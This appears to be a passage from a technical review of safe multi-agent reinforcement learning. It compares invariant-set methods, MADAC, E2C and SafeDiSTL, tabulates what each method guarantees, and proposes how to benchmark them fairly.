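A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) argue that agents shouldn't pursue reward in such states. Li and Azizan require h(x) ≥ 0 at every state x the agents visit, and look for a *controlled invariant set*, in which the agents can stay forever without breaking this constraint.

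Each agent has a task policy for earning reward and a safety policy for keeping the team as far from a violation as possible, regardless of reward. The current invariant set consists of the states from which the joint safety policy never breaks the constraint. The task policy uses only actions that keep the team in this set, and copies the safety policy whenever the team is outside it. The agents update one at a time, which avoids a search through all joint actions.

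Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. The invariant set never shrinks, and the task policies in every round are safe from any state inside it. But the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and exact values for every state, so the agents don't need to explore.

Updating one agent at a time can also make the set too small. Suppose two robots carry a heavy load down a slope, and the load tips over if only one brakes. Neither robot improves safety by braking alone, so the method may classify the slope as unsafe, even though the robots could brake together.

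The deep-learning version, MADAC, learns from experience and has no such guarantee. It measures safety as the smallest value of γₕ^(t+1) h(xₜ) over all future steps t, where γₕ is a discount factor below 1. If the team stays safe forever, this product shrinks towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly zero. An exact calculation can distinguish zero from a negative number, but a small error in a neural network can cause a safe state to be classified as unsafe, or the reverse.

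Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each with two ways of dividing the joints among agents. Overall, it earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few violations or fewer. But early in training on HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to run too fast and broke the limit heavily before they slowed down. MACPO broke it less at first but struggled to reach zero violations, even though HalfCheetah was the simplest of the three robots.

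### When caution stops a team from exploring

Agents can often satisfy a safety constraint by doing nothing. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, using a game where a team had to reach a landmark while an opponent pushed them away. Agents that learned with Lagrange multipliers stood still to avoid collisions and failed the task. Early collisions raise the multiplier, so the collision penalty dominates learning before the agents have learned how to earn reward.

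Caution especially hinders learning in teams because their rewards often require several agents to do the right thing at once. Suppose at least three of six rovers must be at a site together, and each is there independently with probability 0.2. The team then succeeds 9.9% of the time. If caution halves each rover's probability, this falls to 1.6%, so the team has about a sixth as many successes to learn from.

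Many algorithms encourage exploration by rewarding policy entropy, but random actions near other agents can cause collisions. Aydeniz and colleagues' E2C (entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning) rewards varied observations instead. In the simplest version, the bonus is one divided by the number of times the agent has made the same observation in the current episode. For more complex observations, the bonus is log(1 + D), where D is the distance to the kth most similar observation so far. The counts restart in each episode, so the bonus doesn't fade over the run as it does in optimistic methods. Also unlike the bonuses in those methods, it doesn't direct agents towards actions whose costs are uncertain.

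The experiments tested E2C on rover exploration, three games with an adversary (physical deception, keep-away and predator–prey) and two locomotion tasks. The baselines were unconstrained MAPPO and two versions of constrained MAPPO, with and without an entropy reward, which encourages random actions. With six to ten rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO at half the safety cost, which counted collisions. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 50%" in unsafe behaviour is therefore a comparison with agents that had no safety constraint. In one test with a strict limit, constrained MAPPO without the entropy reward had slightly lower safety costs than E2C, but it struggled to learn the task.

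E2C can use a separate limit for each agent or one limit for the team. The team limit led to higher rewards in the hardest rover tests. Aydeniz and colleagues extend the cost bound of Gu and colleagues to team limits, but their proof has the same gap as the original, because it accounts for only one agent's policy change when all the agents may change their policies. The algorithm they tested also replaces the bound with approximations.

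### Dividing a joint cost

When a limit applies to the whole team, all agents usually receive the same penalty, whoever caused the violation. Suppose three robots are pushing a package towards an obstacle. One should push it sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but an equal penalty discourages all three from pushing forward, and they may get stuck.

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide the penalty according to each robot's influence. They write the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time that also gives a numerical safety margin. An episode's cost is its worst violation, so the team incurs a new cost only when a violation exceeds the previous worst, and the new cost is the excess. If the package enters the forbidden zone around an obstacle by 3 centimetres, then 5, then 4, the new costs are 3, 2 and 0.

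A differentiable simulator shows how much a small change in each robot's action would alter the margin over the whole episode. If N is the number of robots, Δc the new cost and w a robot's share of the total influence at that moment, the robot's penalty is

N × Δc × w.

With a new cost of 3 and shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three penalties are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. They average 3, so the division preserves the team's cost. The Lagrange multiplier still depends on the undivided cost, averaged over episodes.

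This design does not count all harm, because once the package has gone 5 centimetres too far, it can stay there for the rest of the episode without further penalty. The shares also measure only the size of a robot's influence, so a robot pushing the package away from an obstacle may receive the largest penalty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the direction of influence and needs gradients of the dynamics, which can be hard to obtain when objects touch.

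SafeDiSTL was compared with unconstrained MAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on three tasks, and each method was trained six times. In the first two tasks, "safe success" means reaching the goal without breaking the joint constraint.

| Task and measure | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | Unconstrained MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle: safe success | 35.6% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
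| Package, two obstacles: safe success | 16.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Package, three obstacles: safe success | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Navigation in radio contact: safe success | 43.9% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Traffic: completed trips, relative to MAPPO | 71.4% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 100% |

In the package task, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two constrained baselines. In navigation, the gain was 11.1 percentage points. In the traffic task, agents control how many vehicles enter a crowded central region. SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and the region was above its limit for 0.3% as long as with unconstrained MAPPO.

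Even so, the trained teams were often unsafe. SafeDiSTL broke the constraint in 18% of episodes with one obstacle and in 83% with three. In navigation, it broke the constraint in 45% of episodes, slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

Zheng and colleagues also tested versions that divide the cost equally. With one obstacle, the best of these achieved 5.6% safe success, compared with SafeDiSTL's 35.6%, which suggests that dividing the cost by influence helps in that task. But in traffic, one of them completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO, more than SafeDiSTL did. It exceeded the limit for 0.5% as long as MAPPO, only slightly longer than SafeDiSTL. The way SafeDiSTL divides the cost therefore doesn't explain its advantage over the baselines in traffic.

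### What each method guarantees

The table lists the exact and neural-network versions of a method separately when both exist. "Training" means the period when agents gather experience, which is when safe exploration matters.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-CSAPO | Regret and net excess of order √T | Two opponents, additive limit, independent transitions, shared plans | Yes, in total over all episodes |
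| c.z.AdaNormalGP | Regret bound; total excess of order γ√T, no offsetting | No transitions; each player's limit depends only on its own actions; smooth rewards and costs | Yes, in total over all rounds |
| CA-CMPG-E with DOPE | Near-equilibrium; expected cost within the limit, with high probability | Potential game, safe start, a strictly safe reply at every turn | Yes, in every episode |
| Safe-M³-UCRL | Crowd's distribution within the limit, with high probability | Many identical, cooperating agents; calibrated model; solvable tightened problem | Yes, at every step |
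| MACPO, exact version | Expected costs within the limits; reward never falls | Exact calculations, safe start, no effect on other agents' later costs | Yes, for every policy used |
| Shields | No forbidden event | Adequate model of the dangers; agents can't bypass the shield | Yes, and after deployment |
| Barrier functions | Agents stay in the safe set | Accurate model of movement; a permitted action always exists | Yes, while the filter is active |
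| Li and Azizan's exact method | Generalised Nash equilibrium; safety at every state in the invariant set | Deterministic dynamics, exact values | Policies in every round are safe inside the set, but agents don't explore |
| MACPO with neural networks, MAPPO-Lagrangian, MADAC, E2C, SafeDiSTL | None | None | No |

An attacker may also interfere after training. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that slightly altering what a few agents observe can greatly increase a trained team's safety costs while barely changing its reward.

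### A test on the same task

The papers that introduced MACPO, multi-agent shields, MADAC, E2C and SafeDiSTL don't compare their methods with any that have a regret bound, and Ding and colleagues published no experiments with UCB-CSAPO. The two kinds of method also address different problems, since UCB-CSAPO requires two opposing agents and most of the deep methods require a team.

A fair comparison could start with two small games whose solutions are known. The couriers' game would suit UCB-CSAPO, though the deep methods would need changes to handle opponents. A cooperative game like the one with the sofa would suit CA-CMPG-E and the deep methods. Researchers could then add agents and states to see when the table-based methods become too slow.

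Such a test should measure the total reward lost during training, the excess over the safety limit (both with and without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones), and the worst episode. It should also check whether the final policy is safe and how much any agent could gain by changing its own policy. Measuring only final reward and safety would miss the heavy violations in MADAC's early training.

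The methods should receive the same prior knowledge where possible. DOPE starts with a safe policy, a shield starts with a model of the dangers, and SafeDiSTL starts with a differentiable simulator. If one method needs something that the others can't use, the comparison should include what was required to obtain it. Violations during tuning should also count toward the total. Aydeniz and colleagues searched over a grid of settings before their main experiments, and outside a simulator every trial run would add collisions.

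SafeDiSTL trained on the package task for 15 million steps, or 30,000 episodes of 500 steps. Testing UCB-CSAPO for that long could show how well it works in practice, but would reveal little about whether its bound is tight, because the bound's constants are so large.

Measuring rare harms requires many evaluation episodes. Zheng and colleagues evaluated each trained navigation policy on 128 starting positions. If a policy had no violations in 128 independent episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 19,000 episodes for each policy to estimate a collision rate near the junction's cap of 0.02 to within 0.002, and more to compare policies at several points during training.
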